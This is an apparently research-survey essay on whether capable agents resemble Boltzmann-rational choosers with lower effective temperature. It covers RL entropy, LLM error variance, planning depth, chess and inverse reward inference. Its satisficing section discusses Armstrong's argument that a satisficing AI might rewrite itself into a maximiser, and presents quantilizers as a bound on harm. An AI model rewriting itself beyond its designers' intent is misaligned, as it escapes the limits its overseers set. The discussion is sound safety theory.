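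The mechanism behind this result is less general than the result suggests, though on its face the result is strong evidence that training makes models more capable by lowering their effective temperature. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) derives how a training step changes entropy. To a first approximation, entropy falls when the actions that earn above-average rewards are ones the model already favours, and rises when they are unlikely.

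For example, suppose a model chooses between two answers and picks the right one 80% of the time. Training that raises this to 90% lowers entropy from 0.50 to 0.33. If the model had started at 20%, the same ten-point gain would have raised entropy from 0.50 to 0.61. Entropy tends to fall in practice because developers usually start from models that already favour good answers.

#### Gains without a loss of entropy

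In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model must lose entropy to gain accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems. In one version, they added an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its level before training. After an initial dip, entropy stayed near that level while accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, kept rising. Final accuracy was higher than in the version without the bonus, where entropy collapsed and accuracy soon levelled off.

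They also compared entropy with average accuracy across benchmarks. The correlation was −0.89 for programming, +0.63 for following instructions, and between −0.15 and +0.42 on five mathematics benchmarks. If lower entropy simply meant greater capability, all of these correlations would be strongly negative.

Lower entropy also didn't make the model better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. After ordinary training, it gave higher probabilities to both its correct and its incorrect responses, and the gap between the two narrowed. Jin and colleagues found that reducing entropy further made this overconfidence worse. In the Boltzmann model, a rise in β shifts probability from worse options to better ones, whereas here the probability of wrong answers also rose.

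Petrenko and colleagues found that training runs with low entropy throughout ended with lower test accuracy, while runs whose entropy differed only in the last few steps performed about equally well. This fits the usual explanation that a model learns from its own attempts and stops finding better methods once its attempts are all alike. The result is weaker evidence about how sharply a finished model should choose. Petrenko and colleagues note that a deterministic policy can still be optimal for a single agent in a fully known task.

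A model's score can also improve while its attempts become less varied. Suppose one model has an even chance of solving each problem in a set, while another always solves 60% of them and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the second model scores higher on average. With eight, the first model solves over 99% of the set at least once, while the second still solves 60%. Petrenko and colleagues describe this pattern in models whose entropy collapses, which do better on one attempt but worse over many.

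Too much entropy is also harmful. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes an "entropy explosion", in which random variation obscures which actions helped, and argues for keeping entropy in a stable middle range. Petrenko and colleagues traced part of the entropy collapse in common training software to a 16-bit number format, whose rounding makes it harder for unlikely actions to gain probability. A model's entropy can therefore fall for reasons unrelated to its capability.

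### Lower decoder temperature and shared mistakes

Developers can also make a model's choices less random after training by lowering the decoder temperature. In 2024, Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model on records of chess games and showed that, at a low temperature, it could outplay every player in those records.

The effect resembles a majority vote, in which scattered errors cancel out. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position and the other 60% split evenly among six worse moves. A model that copies these frequencies plays the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, 73% at 0.5, and about 98% at 0.25.

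Lowering the temperature helps only with mistakes that vary between players, not with ones they share. If 45% of players make the same mistake, 40% find the best move and 15% play something else, a model with a temperature of 0.25 will make that mistake about 61% of the time.

### Random and consistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error varies. They collected at least 30 answers to each question from the same model and split its error into two parts:

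error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance. A share of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a share of 1 means all its errors vary from one attempt to the next.

To study size, they used Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters and grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. As size increased, the share of error due to variance fell on the easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, although the rise was noisy.

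A larger model can be less random even when randomness accounts for a larger share of its error. Suppose that bias and variance each contribute one unit of error in a small model, and that a tenfold increase in size cuts bias to 0.32 and variance to 0.50. Total error drops from 2 to 0.82, but the random share rises from 50% to 61%. On the hardest questions, Hägele and colleagues found that variance did fall more slowly with size than bias.

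We also can't infer much about β from the share. At every β above zero, a Boltzmann-rational agent that knows what its options are worth picks the best one more often than any other. If we treat its most common choice as its average answer, its bias is therefore zero and all of its error comes from variance. So the share can rise while β rises too. A rising share might mean that the Boltzmann model describes larger models' errors better, because a smaller proportion of those errors come from settled false beliefs.

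#### Longer reasoning and more variable errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Their more consistent finding was that errors varied more on the questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions.

Difficulty could explain this, since harder questions need longer reasoning. So Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. Errors were much more variable in the longer half, even though accuracy was about the same in both. This still doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the variability, because a model may reason longer on exactly those attempts that have already gone wrong. When they instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and the random share fell slightly for every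 model except Sonnet 4.

They suggest that small deviations accumulate over a long sequence of steps unless something corrects them. In a simulation that gives this some support, they trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models came closer to that point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, meaning that the models learned where to go sooner than they learned to follow a steady path.

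Averaging several answers is one kind of correction. With o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, while bias stayed the same. Greater capability here comes from less noise, because a system that combines 32 answers from one model has the same knowledge as that model but chooses more consistently. Averaging is hard when an agent acts in the world, because it usually can't undo an action and try again.

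### Depth of reasoning in games

In games, an agent also has to work out what other players will do. In *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tried to separate this skill from sensitivity to payoffs. They tested 22 language models on 13 one-shot games, with 30 trials of each game and a decoder temperature of 1.

Their model assumes that players reason at different levels. A level-0 player chooses at random. A level-1 player responds to level-0 players, a level-2 player responds to players at levels 0 and 1, and so on. The levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ, which is the measure of reasoning depth. A player at level k then chooses by the Boltzmann formula with a coefficient of

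λ(k) = γk,

where γ adjusts for how strongly payoffs affect choices in that particular game.

Depth and sensitivity are only partly separated, because a deeper player is automatically more precise. Suppose one option has a payoff 1 higher than the other whatever the opponent does, so predicting the opponent doesn't help. With γ = 1, a level-1 player still picks the better option 73% of the time and a level-3 player 95%. If a language model picks it 69% of the time overall, both τ = 1 with γ = 1 and τ = 1.8 with γ = 0.5 fit. We can't tell from this frequency alone whether the model is a shallow, sensitive player or a deeper, less sensitive one.

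With that caveat, size alone didn't determine the estimates. Models trained to reason, such as GPT-o1, GPT-o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, had the highest τ in most of the games. But Granite 3.1 3B-MoE, a small model from IBM, had a higher τ than Llama 3.1 405B in all 13 games, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama had a higher τ than the 405-billion-parameter one in eight.

The estimates also varied widely for a single model. GPT-o1 had a τ of 4.7 in a competitive game and 0.14 in a game that, like the prisoner's dilemma, mixes cooperation and conflict. The model is unlikely to have reasoned deeply about one and hardly at all about the other. Perhaps it cooperated in the second game, which would produce a low estimate because the formula is based on players pursuing their own payoffs. GPT-4o-mini's steady cooperation gave it a coefficient of zero for the same reason in the study by Pechon-Elkins and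 Chun.

Changing the prompt could have a similarly large effect. When Jia and colleagues told Claude 3 Opus to reason step by step, its τ rose from 1.1 to 4.3 in a competitive game and fell from 3.4 to 0.3 in a cooperative one, so τ does not look like a stable property of the model in either game.

### Where the measures disagree

The measures disagree for Gemma 4 31B, one of the models that appear in several of these studies. It has the highest coefficient in the portfolio task, and a single ranking best describes its answers to the moral dilemmas, which both seem to fit the claim. But its joke preferences are best described by about three rankings, and when two portfolios are identical, its choice depends almost entirely on their position. A single effective temperature for Gemma 4 would average over these differences.

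The Llama 3.1 results conflict more sharply. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters quadruples κ in the portfolio task, but going from 8 to 405 billion lowers estimated reasoning depth in most of the games. The portfolio task states each portfolio's return and risk, so a model only has to weigh two numbers, and κ mostly reflects how strongly it responds to them. In a game, the value of an option depends on what the opponent will do. A model that predicts the opponent badly can respond strongly to the wrong values, and an observer who computes the values correctly will record its mistakes as noise.

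## Skill as better planning and beliefs, not sharper choice

Poor planning can mislead an agent just as a bad prediction of an opponent can. Several researchers who infer goals from behaviour therefore describe capable agents as looking further ahead, holding truer beliefs or repeating fewer systematic mistakes. On this view, describing agents by a single noise level leaves out important differences between them.

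### A payoff three steps ahead

Suppose an agent reaches a fork in the road and can't turn back after choosing. The left road pays 1 coin at the first step and nothing afterwards. The right road pays nothing for two steps and 10 coins at the third. An agent that counts only the coins within two steps values left at 1 and right at 0, while an agent that looks three steps ahead values them at 1 and 10. If both agents then choose by the Boltzmann formula, they get these results:

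| β | Two-step planner turns right | Its average payoff | Three-step planner turns right | Its average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5 | 50% | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 48% | 5.3 | 71% | 7.4 |
| 1 | 27% | 3.4 | over 99.9% | 10.0 |
| infinite | never | 1.0 | always | 10.0 |

The two-step planner does best when it chooses at random, and every increase in β makes it worse. Looking one step further reverses this. Pitis's proof that return never falls as β rises doesn't apply to the two-step planner, because the proof concerns agents that take the whole future into account.

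A false belief causes the same problem. If an agent looks far enough ahead but thinks a landslide has blocked the right-hand road, a higher β only makes it turn left more reliably. To choose better, it needs to learn that the road is open. The two-step planner could also improve without looking further ahead, by learning to recognise a promising position. If it valued the spot two steps along the right-hand road at 5 coins, it would turn right.

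An observer who knows all the payoffs watches a two-step planner with infinite β choose at many forks. At four out of five forks, the 10 coins are within two steps and the planner chooses correctly. At the rest, they are three steps away and it chooses wrongly. The better path is always worth 9 coins more, so the observer fits β = (ln 4)/9 ≈ 0.15 and expects a 20% error rate at every fork, even though all the errors occur where the coins are three steps away.

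Raising the stakes would show the difference. If every payoff were ten times as large, a Boltzmann-rational agent's odds of choosing correctly would rise from 4:1 to 4¹⁰:1. It would then err about once in a million choices, while the two-step planner would still err at every far fork.

### Planners that stop searching early

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent with limited search. The agent looks for a plan until it has examined a certain number of situations, follows a partial plan towards a promising one, and then searches again. The limit varies randomly between searches, averaging 38 situations with the paper's main settings, though a less persistent planner might average 8. During the search, the Boltzmann formula governs which situations the agent explores next, so the randomness affects the agent's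 actions only indirectly, by changing what it considers.

In one test task, an agent has to collect keys and open doors to reach a coloured gem. It may use up a key on the first door it sees and then find it can no longer reach the gem it wanted. Eight people watched ten attempts, six of them inefficient or failed, and judged which gem the agent was after. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with the planning model's and 0.51 with a Boltzmann model's. The Boltzmann model allows for random steps backwards, so its estimate of the goal shifts too little when an agent goes back to fetch a key.

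This result comes from a small pilot on how people interpret others, and it doesn't show that agents really plan this way. The planning model also identified goals more accurately than ordinary Boltzmann inference in three of four kinds of task, but largely because the Boltzmann values couldn't be calculated in time. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave the Boltzmann version the situations that would come up in advance, the two were about equally accurate.

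*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) estimates each agent's search budget from its behaviour. The method applies to any search that gives an agent a usable result even if it stops early. Each step builds on the one before, so an observer who runs the search once to its maximum depth also learns what an agent with any smaller budget would do. The observer then finds the mix of budgets that best explains the observed choices.

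They first tried this on simulated agents in mazes with five exits. The agents had budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps and the same level of choice noise. The method recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model with a fitted β. That β didn't differ significantly between the agents, even though one looked twenty times as far ahead as another, so the effective temperature didn't reflect a large difference in capability. However, the data came from the budget model itself, so the experiment shows only that this can happen.

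With people, the gains were much smaller. In one game, a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out. The budget is the number of rounds of reasoning the speaker does about how the listener will interpret the words. The weakest players' descriptions fitted speakers who do no such reasoning, and the stronger players' fitted a mixture. But the budget model identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for a model with a fitted β.

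In chess, the budget model predicted 44.2% of players' moves, compared with 43.8% for another search model in which players differ in how much they rely on first impressions. That alternative was not a Boltzmann model. More interestingly, the inferred budget rose with players' ratings and with the time they had to think, as Jacob and colleagues would expect if the budget reflects real search.

### Planning depth and noise in the same people

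Steffen, Marković and colleagues (2023), in *Shorter planning depth and higher response noise during sequential decision-making*, measured planning depth and β together. Their 52 participants, 25 younger adults and 27 over 60, steered a spaceship among six planets for two or three moves at a time. Each move used fuel, and some planets replenished it. The best route often started with a move that looked poor in the short run, so people's first moves showed how far ahead they were planning. Steffen and colleagues calculated the value of each possible first move for planners looking one, two or three moves ahead. They assumed that people chose between moves by applying the Boltzmann formula to these values, with an added bias towards one type of move.

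The younger adults planned 2.1 moves ahead on average, had a β of 1.8 and earned 58% of the maximum score. The older adults planned 1.8 moves ahead, had a β of 1.1 and earned 38%. Depth, β and the model's two other parameters explained 88.2% of the variation in scores. With the other parameters held constant, scores were 0.53 standard deviations higher for each additional standard deviation of depth, and 0.50 higher for each additional standard deviation of β.

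So noise mattered about as much as planning in this task, and neither account is enough by itself. The 88.2% figure is partly circular, because the first moves used to estimate the parameters also counted toward the scores. Steffen and colleagues add that a low β may mean someone used a rule of thumb the model leaves out. Depth doesn't depend only on ability either. Most people planned at least two moves ahead when they had three moves, but fewer than two when they had only two, so they planned less than they could in the easier version. Still, the study could compare the two parameters. Jia and colleagues could not do this with the model they fitted to language models, because it made deeper players automatically more precise.

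#### A third parameter for chess

Kenneth Regan has since added something similar to the chess model. In the original version, a move's scaled loss δ entered the formula as (δ/s)^c. The version in Regan (2025), *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, uses

((δ − hρ)/s)^c,

where ρ comes from the engine's values for the move at different search depths, and a larger h corresponds to shallower thinking. The extra term can make a bad move seem better than it is.

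For example, a move might lose half a scaled pawn but seem only 0.2 worse, because its drawback appears late. With two moves to choose from and the values of s and c that Regan and Haworth originally fitted to 2700-rated players, the smaller apparent loss raises the chance of choosing that move from 14% to about 25%. Their 1600-rated player makes a half-pawn mistake about that often, so without h, this one hidden drawback would look like a loss of 1,100 rating points.

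The parameters also describe different kinds of skill. Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal shared first place at a tournament in Montreal in 1979. Regan gives Karpov an s of 0.016 and a c of 0.307, and Tal an s of 0.026 and a c of 0.365. A lower s and a higher c both indicate greater skill, so each player is better on one parameter. Leaving h aside, and again with only two moves, Karpov would choose a move that is 0.05 pawns worse 27% of the time and Tal 29%. If the move is a full pawn worse, Karpov would choose it 7% of the time and Tal 6%. Karpov therefore has the higher β for the small mistake and Tal for the large one, although with 18 games each, the difference could easily be chance.

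### Mistakes that repeat

Someone who takes the second-best route to work every day is making a systematic mistake. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) point out in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* that when the person's preferences are already known, the standard model can't use such habits to improve its predictions, because it treats each choice as independent of earlier ones. If route B is worth 1 more than route A and β = 2.5, the model gives A a probability of 8% on Monday, and still 8% on Friday after the person has taken A four days in a row.

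Laidlaw and Dragan apply the formula to whole policies instead. A policy π is a complete rule for what to do in every situation, and its probability depends on its expected return J:

p(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π)).

A simplified version of the model allows only two policies, taking A nine days in ten or taking B nine days in ten. Their average daily values differ by 0.8, so with β = 2.5 the first policy starts with a probability of 12% and the second with 88%. The model therefore predicts a 20% chance of A on Monday. After four days of A, nearly all the probability is on the first policy, and the model predicts a 90% chance of A on Friday.

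Their full model has a separate parameter for how random each policy is. This matters for the claim about capability because it separates how good an agent's behaviour is from how much it varies, so an agent can be quite bad at a task and still be perfectly consistent.

They tested the model on recordings of people playing three kitchen layouts of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make soup together. The ordinary Boltzmann model predicted the players' moves no better than chance. The policy version did nearly as well as a model trained on recordings of other players, although it learned about each player only from the current game, which lasted under three minutes. Many of the players' departures from optimal play were evidently habits rather than independent mistakes.

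Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial partners with each model and paired them with simulated players. The partners trained with the policy version again did better, but giving them a memory of the other player's moves made little difference. Their advantage may therefore come more from preparing for a variety of habits than from adapting to a particular one.

### A coefficient that varies with the situation

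*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) proposes a less drastic change, which is to keep the Boltzmann formula but let β depend on the situation. Chess shows why this might help. Regan estimated the quality of moves by players rated 2000 to 2200 at the 2024 World Senior Team Championship. They played like someone rated about 3235 on moves that took them at most ten seconds, and like someone rated about 1235 on moves that took ten to fifteen minutes. Presumably they spent the most time on the hardest positions, since thinking for longer is unlikely to have made them play worse. A single β per player would average over these differences.

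But varying β only changes how strongly an agent favours the better option. At the far forks, the two-step planner always takes the worse road, whereas any β of zero or more gives the better road at least an even chance. A negative β would fit these choices, but it would describe an agent that is trying to lose coins. Varying β is therefore better suited to modelling differences in difficulty than to modelling systematic mistakes.

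### What a wrong coefficient does to inferred values

Choices depend on β and the scale of the rewards only through their product. So if the Boltzmann model is otherwise right and the observer has plenty of data, a wrong β only rescales the inferred rewards. An observer who assumes β = 10 when the true value is 1 will infer reward differences a tenth of their real size, but the ranking of options and the best course of action stay the same. This also holds in tasks with several steps, because multiplying all the rewards by a constant multiplies the value of every plan by that constant.

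Rescaling becomes a problem when it affects some rewards more than others. Suppose a person compares routes with β = 10 but steers with β = 1. Their comparisons show that they prefer scenic roads, which are worth 0.1 more to them, and their steering shows that they prefer smooth roads, which are worth 1 more. They make the better choice 73% of the time in both cases. An observer who uses the same β for both will conclude that scenery and smoothness matter equally, and may recommend a scenic, rough road when the person would prefer a plain, smooth one.

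With little data, β also determines how confident the observer becomes. Ghosal and colleagues prove that when someone makes a choice that loses x, its probability under their true reward is at most exp(−βx). For a loss of 0.5, this limit is 61% at β = 1 but under 1% at β = 10. An observer who assumes a high β therefore tends to favour some other reward that would make the choice correct. Assuming a low β is safer, because if the person never makes mistakes, the true reward is still among the best explanations at every β above zero, and the observer only takes longer to settle on it. In simulations, overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it.

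#### Errors that look like preferences

No positive β can explain mistakes that consistently favour the wrong option. If the observer at the fork doesn't know the payoffs and sees a two-step planner turn left every time, the Boltzmann model implies that the planner prefers what lies on the left. More observations strengthen this conclusion. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives a similar example, in which a short-sighted agent heads for a small reward because a larger one lies beyond its horizon.

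They simulated agents with several kinds of bias in small random decision problems, each with 64 possible reward functions. An observer who treated a biased agent as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10 could end up with worse beliefs than one who ignored the behaviour. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias gave much better results, even when the observer was wrong about its strength.

Some of this damage may come from fixing β at 10. In similar simulations, Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β improved on a default of 1 for short-sighted agents and for agents that care mainly about the most intense moment of an experience. Fitting made no difference for optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. Even where fitting helped, an observer who knew the actual bias often did far better.

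A close fit to behaviour doesn't guarantee that the inferred reward is right either. For the most short-sighted agents that Ghosal and colleagues simulated, a Boltzmann model could match the behaviour closely, but about equally well with every candidate reward.

Imperfect choices can also reveal more about an agent's preferences than perfect ones. An exact maximiser always chooses the better of two options, whether it is better by 0.1 or by 0.5, whereas an agent with β = 10 chooses it 73% of the time in the first case and over 99% in the second. Chan and colleagues found the same effect with planning depth in a driving simulation. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way however much they cared about speed, while those who planned three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared about it enough. An observer who knew how far ahead each driver planned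 could therefore learn more about the preferences of those who planned fewer steps.

#### Overconfidence about erratic agents

The Boltzmann formula can also make an observer too certain of an agent's goal when the agent's behaviour makes no sense. In Masters and Sardina (2019), *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, an agent heads straight for one of three destinations and then starts going in circles. Each loop adds the same amount to the path cost for all three destinations, and the formula depends only on differences between these costs, so it gives the first destination a probability of 98.4% whether the agent has made ten loops or none. Under a widely used variant, the probability rises from 96.9% to 98.4% as the looping continues. Masters and Sardina lower the parameter that plays the role of β as the agent strays further from any sensible plan, which evens out the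 probabilities.

#### Offsetting bias in human feedback

Horter and colleagues use a varying β to correct for bias when they train language models on human comparisons. In their main experiment, three out of four simulated comparisons favoured an answer that reflected a cognitive bias over the correct one. With a single β, the fitted reward of the biased answer exceeds that of the correct answer by (ln 3)/β. A lower β widens this gap and a higher β narrows it, but neither can reverse it. Models trained with a fixed β gave the correct answer about 2% of the time, compared with 42% before this training.

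Separate coefficients can reverse the gap. If β₁ applies to choices of the correct answer and β₂ to choices of the biased answer, the correct answer comes out ahead when β₁ is more than three times β₂. The formula used by Horter and colleagues can produce such a ratio. In the earlier example, it gave a choice unlikely to reflect a bias 49 times the β of one that probably did. The model they trained this way answered correctly 67.6% of the time.

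The method depends on a second language model, the judge, to identify biased choices. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge detected with over 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers was more than 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four kinds where its accuracy was below 55%, the improvement was at most one percentage point. β is only a convenient way to apply the judge's information about which answers to distrust.

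### When a single coefficient is good enough

Some planning errors have no consistent direction, and β can be a good summary of those. Suppose the payoffs beyond a planner's horizon favour the left road as often as the right. The difference in value between the two roads has a part the planner sees and a part it misses. If the two parts vary independently from fork to fork, each along a bell curve centred on zero, the chance of choosing the better road rises smoothly with the total difference. This relationship is very close to the Boltzmann curve, even though the planner adds no noise to its choices.

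In this case, looking further ahead raises β. If each part has a standard deviation of 1, the fitted β is about 1.2. If one more step of planning reveals half of the missing variance, β rises to about 2.1. A falling effective temperature would then fairly describe an agent that had improved only at planning. This may partly explain why the noise estimates for chess players fall so steadily as rating rises, although Regan's need for h suggests that some of what players miss follows a pattern.

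The choice of model also matters less when errors are small. If the right road in the first example paid 1.1 coins instead of 10, the two-step planner would still always turn left, but it would lose only a tenth of a coin each time. If an observer wrongly concluded that it slightly preferred the left road, the mistake would matter little.

More detailed models can mislead an observer who guesses wrongly how the agent searches. In one task used by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. Their method identified the right word 87% of the time when its assumptions about the agent's search were correct. When the agent judged its progress by a cruder rule than the method assumed, accuracy fell to 43%, partly because such agents behave more randomly, which makes their goals harder to infer under any model.

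## Satisficing: whether capable agents stop at good enough

An agent that searches for a plan also has to decide when to stop. In papers from 1955 and 1956, the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people often take the first option that meets their standard instead of looking for the best one, and called this satisficing. The 1955 paper, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, gives the example of someone selling a house who has to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. A seller who regards $15,000 as acceptable takes the first offer of at least that much.

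The seller could be stopping there because they would welcome a better offer but don't think it's worth the wait, or because they need $15,000 to pay off a debt and have no use for more. Greater capability should raise the seller's standard in the first case but needn't in the second.

### Stopping because search is costly

Suppose the values of the options are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent pays c to examine each one. Let r be the lowest value worth accepting. If the agent has found an option worth exactly r, the next one has a probability of 1 − r of being better, and when it is better, the average gain is (1 − r)/2. At the standard, the expected gain from one more look equals its cost:

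(1 − r)²/2 = c, which gives r = 1 − √(2c).

This holds for any c up to ½. Making search a hundred times cheaper has these effects:

| Cost per option (c) | Standard (r) | Options examined, on average | Average value accepted | Average value minus search costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The last column equals the standard. Simon proved a general version of this for the house seller, whose best acceptance price is what the seller can expect to get by refusing today's offer and waiting for later ones.

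So easier search moves the agent towards exact maximisation, much as a larger information budget does. It also raises the fitted β, which means that the more capable agent does have a lower effective temperature here. An observer who knows how the options are distributed, and matches the average value accepted, would estimate β at about 10 in the first row and 100 in the second. The fit is imperfect, because in both rows the fitted model gives a probability of about 14% that the agent accepts an option below its standard, which it never does.

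The derivation assumes that the agent knows c and the distribution of options. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) objected that someone who finds a decision too complex to optimise can hardly be expected to calculate the marginal cost and return of searching. In his example, a house seller starts with a high price, watches the offers and adjusts the price. More generally, people's standards rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. Simon accepted that in the long run this might lead to the same choices as the optimal rule. If so, a more capable agent would end up with a higher standard without working out r.

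#### Larger problems

However, capable agents also take on larger problems. If computation becomes a hundred times cheaper but each candidate design takes a hundred times as much computation to evaluate, c is still 0.02 and the standard is still 0.80. The agent is more capable, since it can now design whole aircraft instead of wings, but its β is still about 10.

Some problems also grow faster than any likely improvement in computer speed. Simon estimated that 16 chess moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ variations, or roughly 30 possibilities per move. At that rate, a computer a billion times faster could extend an exhaustive search by only six moves. In two test positions, Simon needed to examine fewer than 100 variations because he looked for a clearly won position instead of the best one.

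An agent with more computing power could use it to get closer to the optimum of a simplified problem or to find a satisfactory answer to a more realistic one. Simon thought neither approach was better in general. Greater capability therefore reliably raises the agent's standard for a good enough answer only when the problem stays the same.

#### How deep chess players look

Chess players search deeper as they get stronger. In *Depth of Satisficing* (2015), Regan describes work with the graduate student Tamal Biswas on more than a million moves from tournament games. They looked at mistakes that seem good in a shallow search but bad in a deeper one, and estimated that the player stopped searching at the depth just before a chess engine recognises the mistake. For example, in the 2008 world championship, Vladimir Kramnik made a capture that the engine favours at depths 9 to 14. The engine finds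 the reply that refutes it only when it searches deeper.

The estimated stopping depth rose steadily with rating, from near zero for novices to slightly over 10 for the best players. It was lower later in games, when players were short of time. The stopping rule predicts both results if looking further is easier for strong players and harder under time pressure. But the data can't show whether a player was satisfied too early or looked further and missed the refutation anyway.

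### Objectives that a good enough result fulfils

In the simplest version of Simon's model, an outcome is worth 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 otherwise. Simon points out that a chess player who finds a forced checkmate generally plays it without looking for another. The player loses nothing by this, because a win in five moves counts the same as a win in three. A stronger player finds forced mates more often but has no reason to demand a better kind of win.

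A more capable satisficing agent may differ from a less capable one only in how reliably it achieves a good enough result. If a courier has to deliver a parcel by noon, a better courier might succeed 99.9% of the time instead of 90%, but still consider 11:59 no worse than 10:00.

However, an agent that maximises its chance of meeting a standard can always try to make success slightly more certain. Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, gives the example of an agent that wants a fixed number of paperclips and obsessively counts the ones it has. Armstrong contrasts this with an agent that stops once its expected value reaches a target. With a target of nine paperclips, that agent stops when it is 90% sure of having made ten.

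#### Whether a satisficer would turn itself into a maximiser

Armstrong argues that the second agent isn't safe either if it can rewrite itself. A maximiser achieves at least as much expected value as a satisficer, so the agent can reach its target by becoming a maximiser. This may even be the easiest way, because the rewritten agent would then do the hard planning.

A reader replied with a game show in which the agent can succeed only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Sally, whose target is nine paperclips, gets eight if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, she can take nine, or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so her expected total before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would refuse the nine and get ten, for an expected total of (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so Sally rewrites herself as one.

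Sally's problem comes from judging each move separately. If she judged whole plans, she could choose the plan of refusing the nine without any rewriting. Armstrong accepts this but takes it as further support for his argument, because Sally would then already be acting like a maximiser.

Another reply is to apply the standard to the outcome instead of the expected value. A 1% chance of 1,000 paperclips has an expected value of 10, so it meets Armstrong's target, and a maximiser would prefer it to nine paperclips for certain. But if paperclips beyond the ninth count for nothing, the gamble is worth only 0.09, while the certain option is worth 9. An agent with this capped objective would do badly if it handed its decisions to a paperclip maximiser.

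Under Armstrong's argument, a satisficer that already has an acceptable plan has no reason either to change or not to change. Both options meet the target, so the choice depends on how the agent breaks ties. Tie-breaking matters more as capability grows, because a more capable agent can have the same standard but many more ways of meeting it, some of which its designers would never have considered.

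### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) breaks these ties in a specified way. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that the designer first chooses a default distribution of actions, such as what a person would be likely to do. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected value and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their default probabilities.

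With q = 10%, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it is under the default. The expected harm that the objective leaves out is therefore at most ten times what the default would cause. With q = 1%, the limit is a hundred times. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit achieves a higher expected value.

A Boltzmann-rational agent with the same default has no such fixed limit. Suppose an action has a default probability of one in a million, but a flaw in the objective makes it score 20 points higher than every other action. At β = 1, the agent multiplies that action's weight by e²⁰, about 485 million, and takes it 99.8% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 10% takes it with probability at most 1 in 100,000.

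This also answers part of Armstrong's objection. Building a maximiser may be a good way to reach a target, but a quantilizer will rarely do it if people rarely would. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) gives an intuition for relying on human behaviour this way. People who specify an objective may forget some possible failures, but they should remember the mistakes they often make themselves.

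The guarantee is only as good as the default, and it weakens as the quantilizer makes more decisions. With q = 10%, ten decisions in a row can make a particular sequence of actions 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the default. MIRI adds that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value.

The fraction q is a design choice, like the β in Pitis's account of the value of having options. An agent that became much better at predicting consequences would rank actions more accurately, but it would still choose at random from the same fraction of them.

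### A Boltzmann model fitted to a satisficer

Suppose a satisficer has a standard of 0.8, examines the available options in random order and takes the first acceptable one. Its choices are flat above the standard and zero below it. An observer who fits the Boltzmann formula gets a different β from each set of options:

| Values of the options | How often the satisficer takes each | Best-fitting β | What the fitted model predicts |
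|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.85 | 50%, 50% | 0 | 50%, 50% |
| 0.85, 0.75 | 100%, 0% | infinite | 100%, 0% |
| 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 6.0 | 63%, 34%, 3% |
| 1.0, 0.8, 0.7 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 4.2 | 58%, 25%, 17% |

The first two rows have the same gap in value, 0.1, but their fitted coefficients are at opposite extremes. If an observer uses the two pairs equally often, the satisficer takes the better option 75% of the time, which gives a β of about 11. If nine in ten of the pairs are of the second kind, β is about 29. The agent is the same in both cases, so the difference in β comes entirely from the observer's choice of pairs.

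Whether any β fits also depends on how the observer values the options. If the agent gains nothing extra from options above 0.8, the observer should give every acceptable option a value of 1 and every other option a value of 0. The satisficer then always chooses an acceptable option over an unacceptable one and splits evenly between options of equal value, as the Boltzmann formula predicts when β is infinite. An agent can therefore be indifferent between 0.95 and 0.85 without choosing noisily.

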